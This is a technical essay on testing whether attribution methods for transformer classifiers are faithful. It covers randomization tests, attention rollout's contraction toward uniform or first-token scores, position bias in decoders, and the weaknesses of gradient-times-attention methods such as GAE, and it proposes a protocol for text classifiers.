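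The formula also assumes that every order of the tokens is equally likely. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) covers sequences in which each value builds on the previous one. The usual thresholds are too low for such sequences. Token scores could have a similar problem if a model favours the start of a text regardless of the words there.

### Special tokens and punctuation

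Clark and colleagues found that BERT attends heavily to special tokens, and this alone can make two attributions look similar. Suppose [CLS] and [SEP] get the two highest scores in a ten-token input both before and after randomization, and the order of the other eight tokens after randomization is unrelated to their order before. The expected rank correlation is still 0.49. Removing the two special tokens before ranking lowers it to zero.

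Punctuation is harder to handle because it is part of the text. In one of Zafar and colleagues' examples, a news item about a fall in Nokia's shares, the trained model and the model with a random head had the same top eight tokens. These included a comma and a full stop as well as "down", "shares" and "nokia". A model might use punctuation, so excluding it from the comparison could hide a faithful result. It is safer to report the similarity both with and without it.

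### How similar are two properly trained models?

Whether a similarity of 0.7 after randomization is high depends on how similar the attributions of two trained models are, and those don't match perfectly either. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT twice from different starting points on each of four sentiment datasets. For four attribution methods, the two models' scores had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, generally lower for longer texts.

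This ceiling depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different random seeds and compared those that were equally accurate. In their simplest dataset, each ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James", depending on its class. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly identical attributions in all the models, with a high score only for the name.

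They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. No word in these sentences could explain why the model chose that class. Even so, each model's attribution had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of the others, apparently because words at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word tended to get higher scores. (If all pairs of models were equally similar, the correlation between any two would be about 0.5.) Attributions can therefore agree because of word position, even when no word is decisive.

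### Pretrained, random or shuffled weights

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which tests an image method, defines a randomized layer as one reset to its initial value. For an image network trained from scratch, that value is random. For a fine-tuned BERT, resetting could mean restoring the pretrained weights, which already contain much knowledge about language. There are three main options for the reset, and each tests something different.

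Resetting the encoder to its pretrained weights shows whether an attribution depends on what fine-tuning changed, which is sometimes very little. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two encoder layers, so resetting the lower layers would have had no effect. The pretrained encoder also has no classification head. Adding a random head would mix the effect of resetting the encoder with the effect of randomizing the head, so it is better to train a new head while keeping the encoder fixed.

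Randomizing a model's weights tests whether the attribution depends on anything the model learned, in pretraining or afterwards. Much of that learning happens in pretraining. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), BERT models fine-tuned from random weights consistently scored lower than those fine-tuned from pretrained weights. On two tasks, the models fine-tuned from random weights also scored lower than pretrained BERT with no fine-tuning.

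But random networks also differ from one another. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network while studying sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into simpler features. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. Size does matter in attention. In "a fantastic movie", scaled dot products of 0, 2 and 1 gave "fantastic" an attention weight of 0.67. If smaller query and key matrices reduced the dot products to 0, 0.2 and 0.1, its attention weight would be 0.37, close to an even share.

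*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions that a layer can also be randomized by shuffling its trained weights. Shuffling within each matrix keeps all the values, including unusually large ones, and changes only their arrangement. If an attribution stays much the same after shuffling, it may depend on the sizes of the weights but not on the particular connections the model learned.

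Even a completely random transformer transmits information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment with simple classifiers trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal vectors. The classifiers did better than guessing in every layer of the pretrained model, but not significantly better than with 100 random versions of BERT. Different words produce different vectors in a random network too, so a faithful attribution may still retain some structure from the text.

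### Fine-tuning on shuffled labels

The label randomization test is also less clear-cut for a pretrained model. Adebayo and colleagues trained their image networks only on shuffled labels, but a BERT fine-tuned on such labels has already learned in pretraining how "fantastic" differs from "dull", and it probably keeps most of that knowledge. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) found that BERT still had linguistic knowledge in its higher layers after fine-tuning, while in RoBERTa and XLNet this knowledge shifted to the lower layers. Those models were fine-tuned on true labels, however, and memorizing shuffled ones might change the encoder more.

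If the attributions for the true-label and shuffled-label models are similar, the method may be insensitive to what the models learned in fine-tuning. But the two models may also use the same words. To memorize an arbitrary label for each review, a model needs words that distinguish that review from others. A striking adjective can do this while also revealing the reviewer's opinion. It would help to compare both attributions with those from a third model, made of the pretrained encoder and a newly trained head. If all three are alike, the method is mostly picking up features that existed before fine-tuning, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

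A clear difference is easier to interpret because it shows that the labels affected the attribution. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients looked quite different for a BERT trained on shuffled labels, but they judged this by looking at displayed examples.

### A protocol for a text classifier

The following protocol combines these findings. None of the studies above used all of it, and the numbers of texts and models are suggestions.

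1. Choose at least 200 test texts with 20 or more tokens each, from every class. This prevents chance correlations in a few short sentences from deciding the result.
2. Explain the score of the same class in every model, or the difference between the two scores if there are only two classes. Keep the signs if the method has them, and report results for absolute values separately. A strong negative correlation with signs and a strong positive one without them would reveal that a random head has swapped the labels.
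3. For methods that multiply by the input, test a version without the multiplier too. This shows how much of the similarity comes from the embeddings themselves.
4. Remove special tokens before ranking, and repeat the analysis without punctuation, so that a few tokens can't dominate the correlation.
5. Fine-tune five more copies of the classifier with different seeds. Their similarity to the original is the ceiling for this task. For a floor, compare attributions for different texts of equal length, which can agree only through position.
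6. Make 20 networks with random weights matched in size to the trained ones, and 20 with shuffled weights. Randomize them layer by layer, with the word embeddings as a separate step. Also train a new head on the fixed pretrained encoder. This separates the effects of fine-tuning, pretraining and the size of the weights.
7. Record each network's accuracy and how often it predicts its most common class. A network that still classifies well, or that always gives the same answer, isn't a fair test of the method.
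8. Compute the rank correlation and the top-quarter overlap for each text, then average them within each network and show all the averages. A median alone can hide opposite results. Count the texts with no defined correlation, too. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), some randomized image networks gave every feature the same score, which leaves nothing to rank.
9. Count how many of the B fully randomized networks of one kind are at least as similar to the original as one retrained copy is. Adding 1 to this count and dividing by B + 1 gives a p-value, following the general recipe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. With 20 networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, so fewer than 19 could never give a result at the usual 5% level.
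10. Fine-tune several models on shuffled labels, check that they have memorized them, and compare their attributions with those from steps 5 and 6. Without the pretrained encoder as a reference, a high similarity would be impossible to interpret.

Most of the extra networks require no training, so the main cost is in steps 5 and 10.

Suppose the average correlation with the original is 0.85 for the retrained copies, 0.80 for the pretrained encoder with a new head, and 0.15 for the random networks, with a floor of 0.10. The method then depends on learned weights, but mostly on those from pretraining. It would be a poor tool for studying what the classifier learned from its labelled examples, unless fine-tuning had changed the model very little. If the random networks also reached 0.80, with special tokens removed and the floor still at 0.10, the method would have failed the test.

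## Do attention weights and rollout change when the model is randomized?

Randomizing only the classifier head's weights doesn't change the scores from raw attention, attention rollout or attention flow, because these methods don't use the head. The rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization is therefore exactly 1.

That result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because a classifier with a random head may still use much the same words as before, as Zafar and colleagues' models apparently did. A head whose weights are all zero is a clearer case. The classifier then gives the same answer to every text, so no token affects the answer. A faithful attribution would give every token a score of zero, but the attention heat map would not change.

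Most of the top layer's parameters, about five-sixths in BERT, have no effect on the heat map either. The layer's attention weights depend on its queries and keys, while its value matrices, output matrix and feed-forward network only affect later computations. The formulas alone don't determine what happens to the heat map when whole layers are randomized, including their queries and keys.

### An experiment on T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

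The Oxford thesis *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* includes such an experiment. It covers two groups of four models. The first group is T5 encoders with 11, 20, 35 and 110 million parameters. The second is BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and another T5 encoder, with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters each. Its author fine-tuned each model on three datasets, for a total of 24 fine-tuned models. The main results come from film-review sentences with an added word that determines the label. The trends were the same on two datasets of sentence pairs.

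The author randomized each layer as a unit, first in a cascade from the output end and then one layer at a time. After each step came new attributions for 50 texts and their rank correlation with the original ones. The five methods were plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and average attention, which is the weight a token receives averaged over all positions, heads and layers. These are the results of the cascade:

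| Method | Two smallest T5 encoders | Larger T5 encoders, BERT, RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient methods | Near zero after one or two layers | Near zero after one or two layers | Near zero after one or two layers |
| Average attention | Gradual decline | Gradual decline | No visible change |
| Attention rollout | Gradual decline | No change until the last few layers, then a rapid fall to zero | No visible change |

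The cascade starts at the output, so "the last few layers" are those closest to the input. In the larger encoders, rollout ranked tokens the same way whether the upper layers were trained or random.

The gradient methods clearly depend on the weights, but a rapid fall in their correlations to zero doesn't show that they are faithful. Correlations also fall quickly when the scores are noisy, as Binder and colleagues pointed out for images, and a random layer can reverse the signs of all the scores. The thesis mentions sign changes as a likely cause, and a few of its correlations were negative. It leaves out LIME and KernelSHAP, which mask parts of the text, because they don't use the weights directly. That isn't a good reason, since randomizing the weights changes the outputs they rely on.

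This student project used only one fine-tuned model per combination of architecture and dataset, which the thesis lists as a weakness, and the thesis mentions no repeated random draws. It also doesn't compare retrained copies of a model, which would give a ceiling for the correlations, or report how accurate the models were after each randomization step. Small differences between its curves therefore mean little. A correlation that stays at 1 through several randomized layers is too large an effect to be chance, but one set of models can't show how general it is. The best reason to take these results seriously is that simple mathematics predicts most of them.

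### Why average attention declines gradually

In a model with 12 layers, average attention is the mean of 12 sets of scores. Randomizing the top layer replaces one of them and leaves the other 11 exactly as they were, because lower layers don't depend on higher ones. Suppose the scores from different layers are unrelated and equally variable. After k of L layers have become random, the expected correlation with the original average is then about

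(L − k)/L

This is 0.92 after one of 12 layers and 0.5 after six. It falls in a straight line, much like the decline in the thesis, even though the calculation assumes that randomization completely scrambles the attention in every layer it reaches. The regularity comes from the averaging, but the thesis treats the decline as a sign that average attention depends on the parameters in a regular way, and suggests that the method may be useful for small models. Plotting each layer's attention separately would show much more clearly how much that layer's weights matter.

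### Why rollout ignores the upper layers

The thesis suggests that the product of attention matrices reaches a fixed point after a few layers. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, provide the mathematics to check this idea. In a rollout matrix, row i contains the token scores for position i. The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how different the rows are. To compute it, take two rows, add up the absolute differences between their entries, and halve the sum. κ is the largest result for any pair of rows:

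κ(P) = ½ maxᵢ,ₖ Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|

κ is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows give weight to no common token. In the earlier three-token rollout example, the halved rows of layer 1 were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The first and third differ most, by 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 1.1, so κ is half of that, 0.55.

Let v be the average of the rows of a rollout matrix for d tokens. Biccari and colleagues prove that the largest total difference between any row and v is at least κ and at most 2κ(d − 1)/d. So if κ is tiny, every position has almost the same token scores, and the matrix is close to a rank-one matrix in which every row is v. The theorem follows directly from results about products of probability matrices that go back to the 1950s.

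They measured κ in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, such as albumin and glucose, with each variable as a token. They trained networks of different depths on data from 12,744 people, three times per depth, and averaged the rollout matrices over the people in the test set. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what κ would be if attention were the same at every position in every layer, so that only rollout's identity matrices made the rows differ.

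| Layers | Measured κ | κ if attention is the same at every position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The measured values were within a factor of two of the calculated ones. Rollout gives the identity matrix a weight of one half in every layer, so in these networks the difference between rows roughly halved with each layer. Meanwhile, the networks predicted age about equally well at every depth.

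Rollout can be almost unaffected by a model's upper layers. Let P be the product of the lower layers' matrices and U the product of the upper layers' matrices, so that the rollout matrix is UP. The entries in each row of U are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each row of UP is a weighted average of the rows of P. If the rows of P are almost equal, UP is almost the same whatever the weights in U are.

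For example, suppose the rows of P are (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), (0.31, 0.49, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.49, 0.21), which gives a κ of 0.01. An upper layer that puts weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on these rows produces token scores of 0.301, 0.498 and 0.201. An upper layer with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 produces 0.301, 0.491 and 0.208. The two layers weight different positions most heavily, but the scores hardly differ and the ranking is the same. In general, replacing U with any other upper layers can shift at most a share κ(P) of the total score between tokens. Two tokens can swap ranks only if their scores differ by less than 2κ(P).

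Cascading randomization changes U first and doesn't change P until it reaches the lower layers. Once only a few trained layers remain, the rows of P differ enough for the random layers above to matter, and soon afterwards P is random too. The correlation should therefore stay near 1 for a long time and then fall quickly, as it did in the larger encoders. In a model with few layers, the rows of P are never nearly equal, so the correlation starts to fall earlier.

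Binder and colleagues warned that a faithful attribution may stay partly similar while the lower layers still work. This is a weak defence of rollout, because the limit on how much its scores can change holds for any upper layers. Even if those layers ignored every position except one, rollout would give almost the same scores.

### How strong is this effect in pretrained models?

The networks in the age study were small, and their attention was nearly the same at every position. In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) measured the coefficient κ in DINOv2, a family of pretrained image transformers. Averaged over 512 images, the rollout matrix had a κ of 0.093 and 0.075 in the two versions with 12 layers, and 0.0022 in DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers. If attention had been the same at every position, 12 layers would have given a κ of 0.00024.

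In the larger 12-layer version, κ fell by about a fifth per layer on average. If every layer contributed equally, the lower six layers would have a κ of about 0.27, and the upper six could still shift up to 27% of the total score, enough to change many rankings. For a single image, κ should be higher, because averaging rollout matrices over images can only reduce κ or leave it unchanged.

So standard rollout in a 12-layer transformer may respond more to randomization than the thesis's version did. A likely reason is that the thesis multiplies the attention matrices without adding the identity, which omits the residual connections and generally makes the rows more alike. The thesis also averages the scores over all positions, whereas the standard method uses only the row for the position that feeds the classifier. These studies don't establish how flat the curve would be with the standard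 formula.

Multiplying the κ values of the individual layers gives a valid upper limit on κ for the whole rollout matrix. However, Rola found that this limit was five to thirty times too high in DINOv2, even though Biccari and colleagues' estimate for each layer was almost always exact for the image patches. A large limit therefore doesn't show that the upper layers matter. Finding out whether they do requires computing κ for the rollout matrix itself.

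### What rollout leaves out

Programs use DINOv2-L's patch vectors to outline objects and to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph, so the vectors must differ from patch to patch, even though a κ of 0.0022 seems to imply that they are nearly the same. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that keep them distinct must lie outside the rollout calculation. Rollout omits the value matrices, the feed-forward layers and normalization. It also assumes that residual connections have a share of one half, whereas DINOv2 uses learned scaling factors.

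This can happen with just two tokens. Suppose their vectors are the single numbers 1 and 3, and each token attends only to the other. The rows of the attention matrix, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are completely different, but averaging the matrix with the identity makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so rollout gives both positions the same mixture of the two tokens. If the value matrix multiplies each number by 0.5, the first position becomes 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and the second becomes 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. These outputs differ because each position keeps its own number in full and adds only half of the other.

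Equal rows in a rollout matrix therefore show only that rollout can no longer distinguish the positions, although the model may still do so easily. This makes rollout's insensitivity to the upper layers a more serious fault, because the choice of which positions those layers attend to can matter a great deal unless they receive the same vector at every position.

The contraction argument doesn't cover attention flow, which isn't a product of matrices. None of these studies randomized a model to test flow.

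### Why nothing changed in GPT-2

Rola left out decoders such as GPT-2 because the causal mask changes what κ measures. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention matrix, and of every rollout matrix, is (1, 0, 0, …). If all the rows become equal, they must all equal this one, so the first token gets the entire score. An encoder has no causal mask, so its rows could become equal to any set of weights.

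A decoder with no training at all shows the consequences. As *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) points out, queries and keys are unrelated before training, so their dot products are close to zero on average and each position spreads its attention about evenly over the positions it can attend to. With four tokens, the attention weights at the last position are 1/4 each. Averaging with the identity turns them into 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8. The corresponding shares of token 1 at the four positions are 1, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8. After two layers, token 1 therefore has a rollout score at the last position of

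1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/6 + 5/8 × 1/8 = 0.255

The paper gives an exact formula for any number of layers. For token 1 of four, after H layers, it becomes

1 − 3(3/4)ᴴ + 3(2/3)ᴴ − (5/8)ᴴ

The last three terms shrink towards zero as H increases, which leaves a score of 1. The table shows all four scores at the last position. In its final row, attention has a 10% share in each layer and the residual connection has 90%.

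| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention share 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 12 layers, attention share 50% | 0.925 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 12 layers, attention share 10% | 0.297 | 0.176 | 0.134 | 0.392 |

After two layers, the last token ranks first because of its own residual connection. From the fifth layer on, the ranking is the order of the tokens in the text, and GPT-2 has 12 layers. In a longer text, all tokens except the last are always ranked in input order, but the last can stay a few places higher than that order would put it.

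The thesis's versions of the two attention methods rank tokens in input order even more reliably. With even attention, a token's average weight falls steadily from the start of the text to the end, as in the earlier six-token example. Rollout without the identity matrix, averaged over positions, also gives exact input order after any number of layers. Both methods would therefore rank tokens by position in a GPT-2 with random weights and nearly even attention.

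For the correlation to stay near 1, the trained GPT-2 must rank them by position too. The thesis suggests that it mostly does, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this of rollout. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that under a causal mask the product of the attention matrices converges to the first token as layers are added, whatever the text says. Softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, so in every layer some of each later token's share moves to earlier tokens, and the mask prevents any of it from moving back. The share of token j after t layers is at most

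C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are positive constants below 1 that depend on the network. This upper limit falls faster for later tokens, although it doesn't fix their exact order. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices stay within certain bounds, and it leaves out residual connections, as the thesis's formula does. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens, which many newer decoders have, work against the drift towards the first token.

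The theorem doesn't cover average attention, which doesn't multiply layers. For that method, the explanation depends on how uneven the trained GPT-2's attention is, which the thesis doesn't report.

The mask also explains why the same methods appear to pass the test in an encoder. When a random encoder spreads its attention evenly, all tokens have nearly equal scores, so accidental differences decide the ranking and its correlation with the trained model's ranking falls to about zero. When a random decoder spreads its attention evenly, the mask makes the ranking follow input order. The random attention contains almost no information about the words in either model, but the test shows complete sensitivity in the encoder and none in the decoder. Comparing different texts of equal length would have revealed this problem, because if position dominates in GPT-2, as the thesis suggests, two unrelated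 sentences would also have nearly identical rankings.

### Does the model favour the first token, or only rollout?

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to a small change at each position, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They also blanked out tokens as a check. Rollout ranks the first token highest, but measured influence was typically highest at both ends of the text and lower in the middle.

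Rollout scores did not have this shape. They defined error as the average distance the scores would have to move to match the measured influence, as a share of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 for the standard version, so adding the identity matrix with a share of one half barely helped. They also prove that if attention has any fixed share, however small, rollout collapses onto the first token in a deep enough network.

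The error fell to 0.09 when they estimated attention's share separately for each layer. They add the length of the attention update to the length of the layer's output, subtract the length of the input, and divide by twice the length of the output. For an input of length 10 and a perpendicular update of length 2, the output has length 10.2 and attention's share is 0.11. Shares of this size produce high scores at both ends, as the final row of the four-token table shows.

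The improved version is evidence about position only. In the models whose position encoding allowed it, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the calculation entirely, and it still closely matched average influence. A calculation that ignores the words can't identify which of them mattered in a particular text. The result does show that standard rollout greatly exaggerates the importance of early tokens in a decoder, so its constant ranking in GPT-2 doesn't faithfully describe a constant bias in the model.

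### Trained and random networks can still differ

Rollout doesn't always give the same scores for trained and random networks. Biccari and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the average row v and a row in which all 72 variables have equal scores. The sum was between 0.13 and 0.16 for trained networks, depending on depth, and 0.018 for networks with random initial weights. The trained and random rows also differed by about 0.15, so training moved roughly 7.5% of the total score to different variables. For the 11-layer network, the six highest-ranked variables changed as well.

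This is compatible with nearly equal rows. A small κ means that all positions have the same token scores, but those scores can be even or concentrated on a single token. In an encoder, the scores depend on the attention weights, particularly in the lower layers. The random networks may happen to show this. Their distance from equal scores was 0.018272 at 9 layers and at every greater depth up to 20. If the same random seeds gave all these networks the same lower layers, adding up to 11 layers did not change the distance in the first six decimal places.

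The difference between trained and random scores rules out the most extreme criticism, that rollout in an encoder ignores the weights altogether. It is weak evidence for anything more. Biccari and colleagues compared the trained networks with initial weights, which usually produce nearly even attention. Training may simply have made the query and key matrices larger, which by itself makes attention less even. Random weights matched in size to the trained ones, or shuffled weights, would have been a better comparison. The experiment also used one group of patients and three training runs per depth. (A second dataset, generated by ChatGPT, served only as an illustration.)

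A comparison with a gradient-based attribution method is inconclusive. In the averages for each depth, the two methods shared three to five of their top six variables, where chance would give an average of 0.5. But their rankings of all 72 variables were almost uncorrelated. Rollout rankings from separately trained networks correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.80, so instability between runs can't explain all of the disagreement between the two methods.

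Even a large and stable difference between trained and random networks wouldn't show that rollout is faithful. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that attention-based methods reveal internal routing and don't measure a token's influence on the prediction. Suppose training teaches a network to attend strongly to albumin, but also shrinks the value vectors at albumin's position until they add almost nothing to other positions. Rollout would give albumin a high score in the trained network and an ordinary one in a random network, so it would pass the randomization test even though the attention it describes carries almost no information.

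## How do gradient-times-attention methods fare under testing?

Setting all the weights in the classifier head to zero changes the heat maps of gradient-times-attention methods, but not those of raw attention or rollout. The output then no longer depends on the attention weights, so all the gradients are zero and gradient-times-attention methods correctly give every token a score of zero. This can be shown from the formula alone.

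It is less obvious how much a random classifier head would change the scores, because it changes only the gradients and not the attention weights. For one attention head, the product for position j is aⱼ(f(xⱼ) · g), where aⱼ is the attention weight, f(xⱼ) is the transformed vector that Kobayashi and colleagues measure, and g is the gradient of the output at the position that attends. A random classifier head gives g a roughly random direction. The product is then about as likely to be negative as positive, but its typical size is still proportional to aⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. GAE sets the negative products to zero and averages over many attention heads, so its scores may be close to norm-based attention weights. GAE could therefore still produce a fairly orderly heat map unrelated to the task. This argument assumes that the attention heads' vectors point in unrelated directions, which may not be true of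 a real model.

### What the gradient leaves out

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an attention weight. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates the effect of reducing the weight to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose a classifier adds up the words' contributions but caps its output at 1, and "fantastic" contributes 2 while the other words contribute nothing. Slightly less attention to "fantastic" would leave the output at 1, so the gradient and the word's score are both zero, even though deleting the word would lower the output from 1 to 0.

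The product also assumes that one weight can fall while the others stay the same, although softmax weights always add up to 1. In a network with a single attention layer, gradient-times-attention gives position i a score of αᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the number the output layer in effect assigns to that position. If every sᵢ is 5, removing any weight and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith did, leaves the output unchanged. Yet the product gives a score of 4 to a position with a weight of 0.8 and a score of 1 to a position with a weight of 0.2, so it again ranks positions by raw attention.

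GAE and the earlier method by Chefer and colleagues also lose the direction of a token's influence, because they discard negative products.

### Does the highest-scored token support the prediction?

Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test checks the direction of a token's influence. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score and measures how the model's confidence in its original prediction changes. Confidence should fall if the score is positive and rise if it is negative. The test counts a violation when the sign of the score disagrees with the change. To make the results depend less on how the token was removed, they averaged over three methods: deleting the token, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

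They tested nine attribution methods on six tasks with nine datasets:

- sentiment analysis (SST and Yelp)
- topic classification (AG News and 20 Newsgroups)
- detecting paraphrases (Quora question pairs)
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI)
- answering questions about short texts (bAbI)
- answering questions about images (VQA 2.0 and GQA)

The models tested on text tasks were recurrent or convolutional networks with one attention layer. The two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were tested only on questions about images. The table gives the percentage of violations.

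| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Norm-based weights | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Gradient × input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Gradient-times-attention, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Relevance propagation to the last layer's attention | – | 46.1 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with relevance propagation | – | 26.5 |
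| GAE | – | 21.2 |

In the transformers, raw attention and rollout were hardly better than random scores, while the three methods that multiply by the gradient of attention were clearly better. GAE also had the best average on Liu and colleagues' four other measures, three of which remove or keep groups of high-scoring tokens. This is good evidence for GAE in these two models, but it doesn't show how GAE would do in a text classifier such as BERT.

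Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's poor result to its lack of negative scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because GAE's scores are never negative either. For methods without negative scores, the test only checks whether the top token supports the prediction. GAE does well because its top token usually does, and it isn't penalised for giving opposing tokens a score of zero.

An experiment with parts of the gradient supports this reading. These are the percentages of violations:

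| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying attention weights by the size of the gradient keeps every score positive, yet it reduced violations at least as much as multiplying by the sign alone. This is because a token with a large effect is more likely to support the predicted class, which is the class with the highest probability. Size and sign each reduce violations, and using both reduces them much more than using either alone.

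Most other measures missed the problem because they remove or keep between 5% and 90% of the tokens and average the results. Liu and colleagues found that tokens just below the top often did have the direction their scores indicated, so averaging can hide a wrong sign at the top. Another measure, a rank correlation, missed it because it compares only absolute values. When Liu and colleagues grouped the LXMERT examples by how often they produced violations, every group scored nearly the same on the older measures.

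The violation test also has a weakness, because it ignores the size of the effect. A rise in confidence from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If removing one token barely matters, the direction of the change is close to random, and even a faithful attribution would have many violations. This may partly explain why the violation rate for gradient × input rose from 12% in the simpler models to 50% in the transformers. Liu and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that depth itself is a cause, since violations became more common for almost all methods when they added layers to the simpler models.

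### What does GAE compute?

GAE is a form of rollout, with each attention matrix replaced by a weighted matrix Ā that contains the averaged positive products. For three layers, its scores are the [CLS] row of

(I + Ā₃)(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁)

Multiplying this out gives the identity matrix, the sum Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃, and products of two or three of the matrices. Cui and Fan built a very small transformer to find out which of these terms determine the scores.

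The model has three layers with one head each, fixed attention matrices and residual connections, but no value matrices or feed-forward layers. The input consists of a [CLS] vector of zeros and two image patches, whose numbers add up to 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. The output, 0.0955, is the sum of the numbers in the final [CLS] vector. Because the model is linear, we can calculate exactly how much each patch contributes and compare the results with GAE's.

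| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 0.0439 | 0.0516 |
| GAE, from the sum of the matrices | 0.0472 | 0.0496 |
| GAE, from their products | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |

GAE ranks the patches correctly, and nearly all of each score comes from the sum of the weighted matrices. According to Cui and Fan, GAE works in essentially the same way in full-sized models. They computed these matrices in a base-sized vision transformer for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The average entry was about 0.00002, so products of entries should be negligible.

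The average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few entries could still be large enough for the products to matter. Each matrix has 197 × 197 entries, which add up to about 0.8 on average, and in the last layer the whole total is in the [CLS] row, since the classifier uses no other position. A second experiment is more convincing. Cui and Fan removed patches in the order given by GAE and in the order given by the sum alone, and the results were nearly identical.

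If the sum dominates, GAE largely loses rollout's intended function, which is to trace mixed positions back to the input tokens by multiplying matrices. The sum instead attributes everything [CLS] draws from a position in each layer to the token that started there. In the small model, about a quarter of the value at patch 1's position before the third layer comes from patch 2, but the sum attributes it to patch 1. This error doesn't change the ranking here, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

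Cui and Fan object mainly to adding the sum and the products together. Suppose a model predicts the length of an object in metres. Each entry of a weighted matrix is a contribution in metres, the product of two matrices is in square metres, and the product of three is in cubic metres. Adding these quantities makes no sense, and the result depends on the unit chosen.

In their example, if we multiply the patches by 10,000 and keep the attention fixed, the patches' exact shares of the output stay at 46% and 54%. GAE's shares change from 49% and 51% to 36% and 64%, because the products now dominate. The ranking can change too. Suppose both patches have the same vector, with entries that add up to 0.01. The exact shares are 53% and 47%, and GAE gives 54% and 46%. If we multiply both vectors by 1,000, the exact shares don't change, but GAE gives 45% and 55%, which ranks the wrong patch first.

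A real transformer's attention would usually change with its input, as Cui and Fan acknowledge by keeping it fixed. But multiplying all the weights and biases of the classifier head by a constant has the same effect on GAE without changing the model's attention or predicted classes. It changes the gradients, and therefore the balance between sum and products. For the same reason, explaining a probability instead of the raw class score can change a GAE heat map. An attribution shouldn't depend on such choices, so the objection is sound, although the effect may be small in practice. Only four of 2.3 billion weighted entries in the vision transformer were 1 or more, compared with 1,025 of 26.5 billion in DETR, a model that locates objects in pictures.

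Cui and Fan also criticise GAE for relying on gradients, which treat a nonlinear model as linear, and for failing a requirement called Sensitivity. Under this requirement, a feature must get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the output, which gradients violate on the capped classifier above. They propose instead adding up the Integrated Gradients scores of each position over all layers. This deals with the problem of units and reduces the error from local gradients, but it still credits each position in the higher layers to the token that started there. Cui and Fan show example images and measure how closely the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the output, but they don't test whether the new method identifies important patches better than GAE.

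### Changing the target class

An image classifier may score the same photograph for both "dog" and "hatchet". *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that an attribution method isn't sensitive to the class if it produces very similar heat maps for two different classes. Raw attention, rollout and flow always fail this check because their heat maps are identical for every class.

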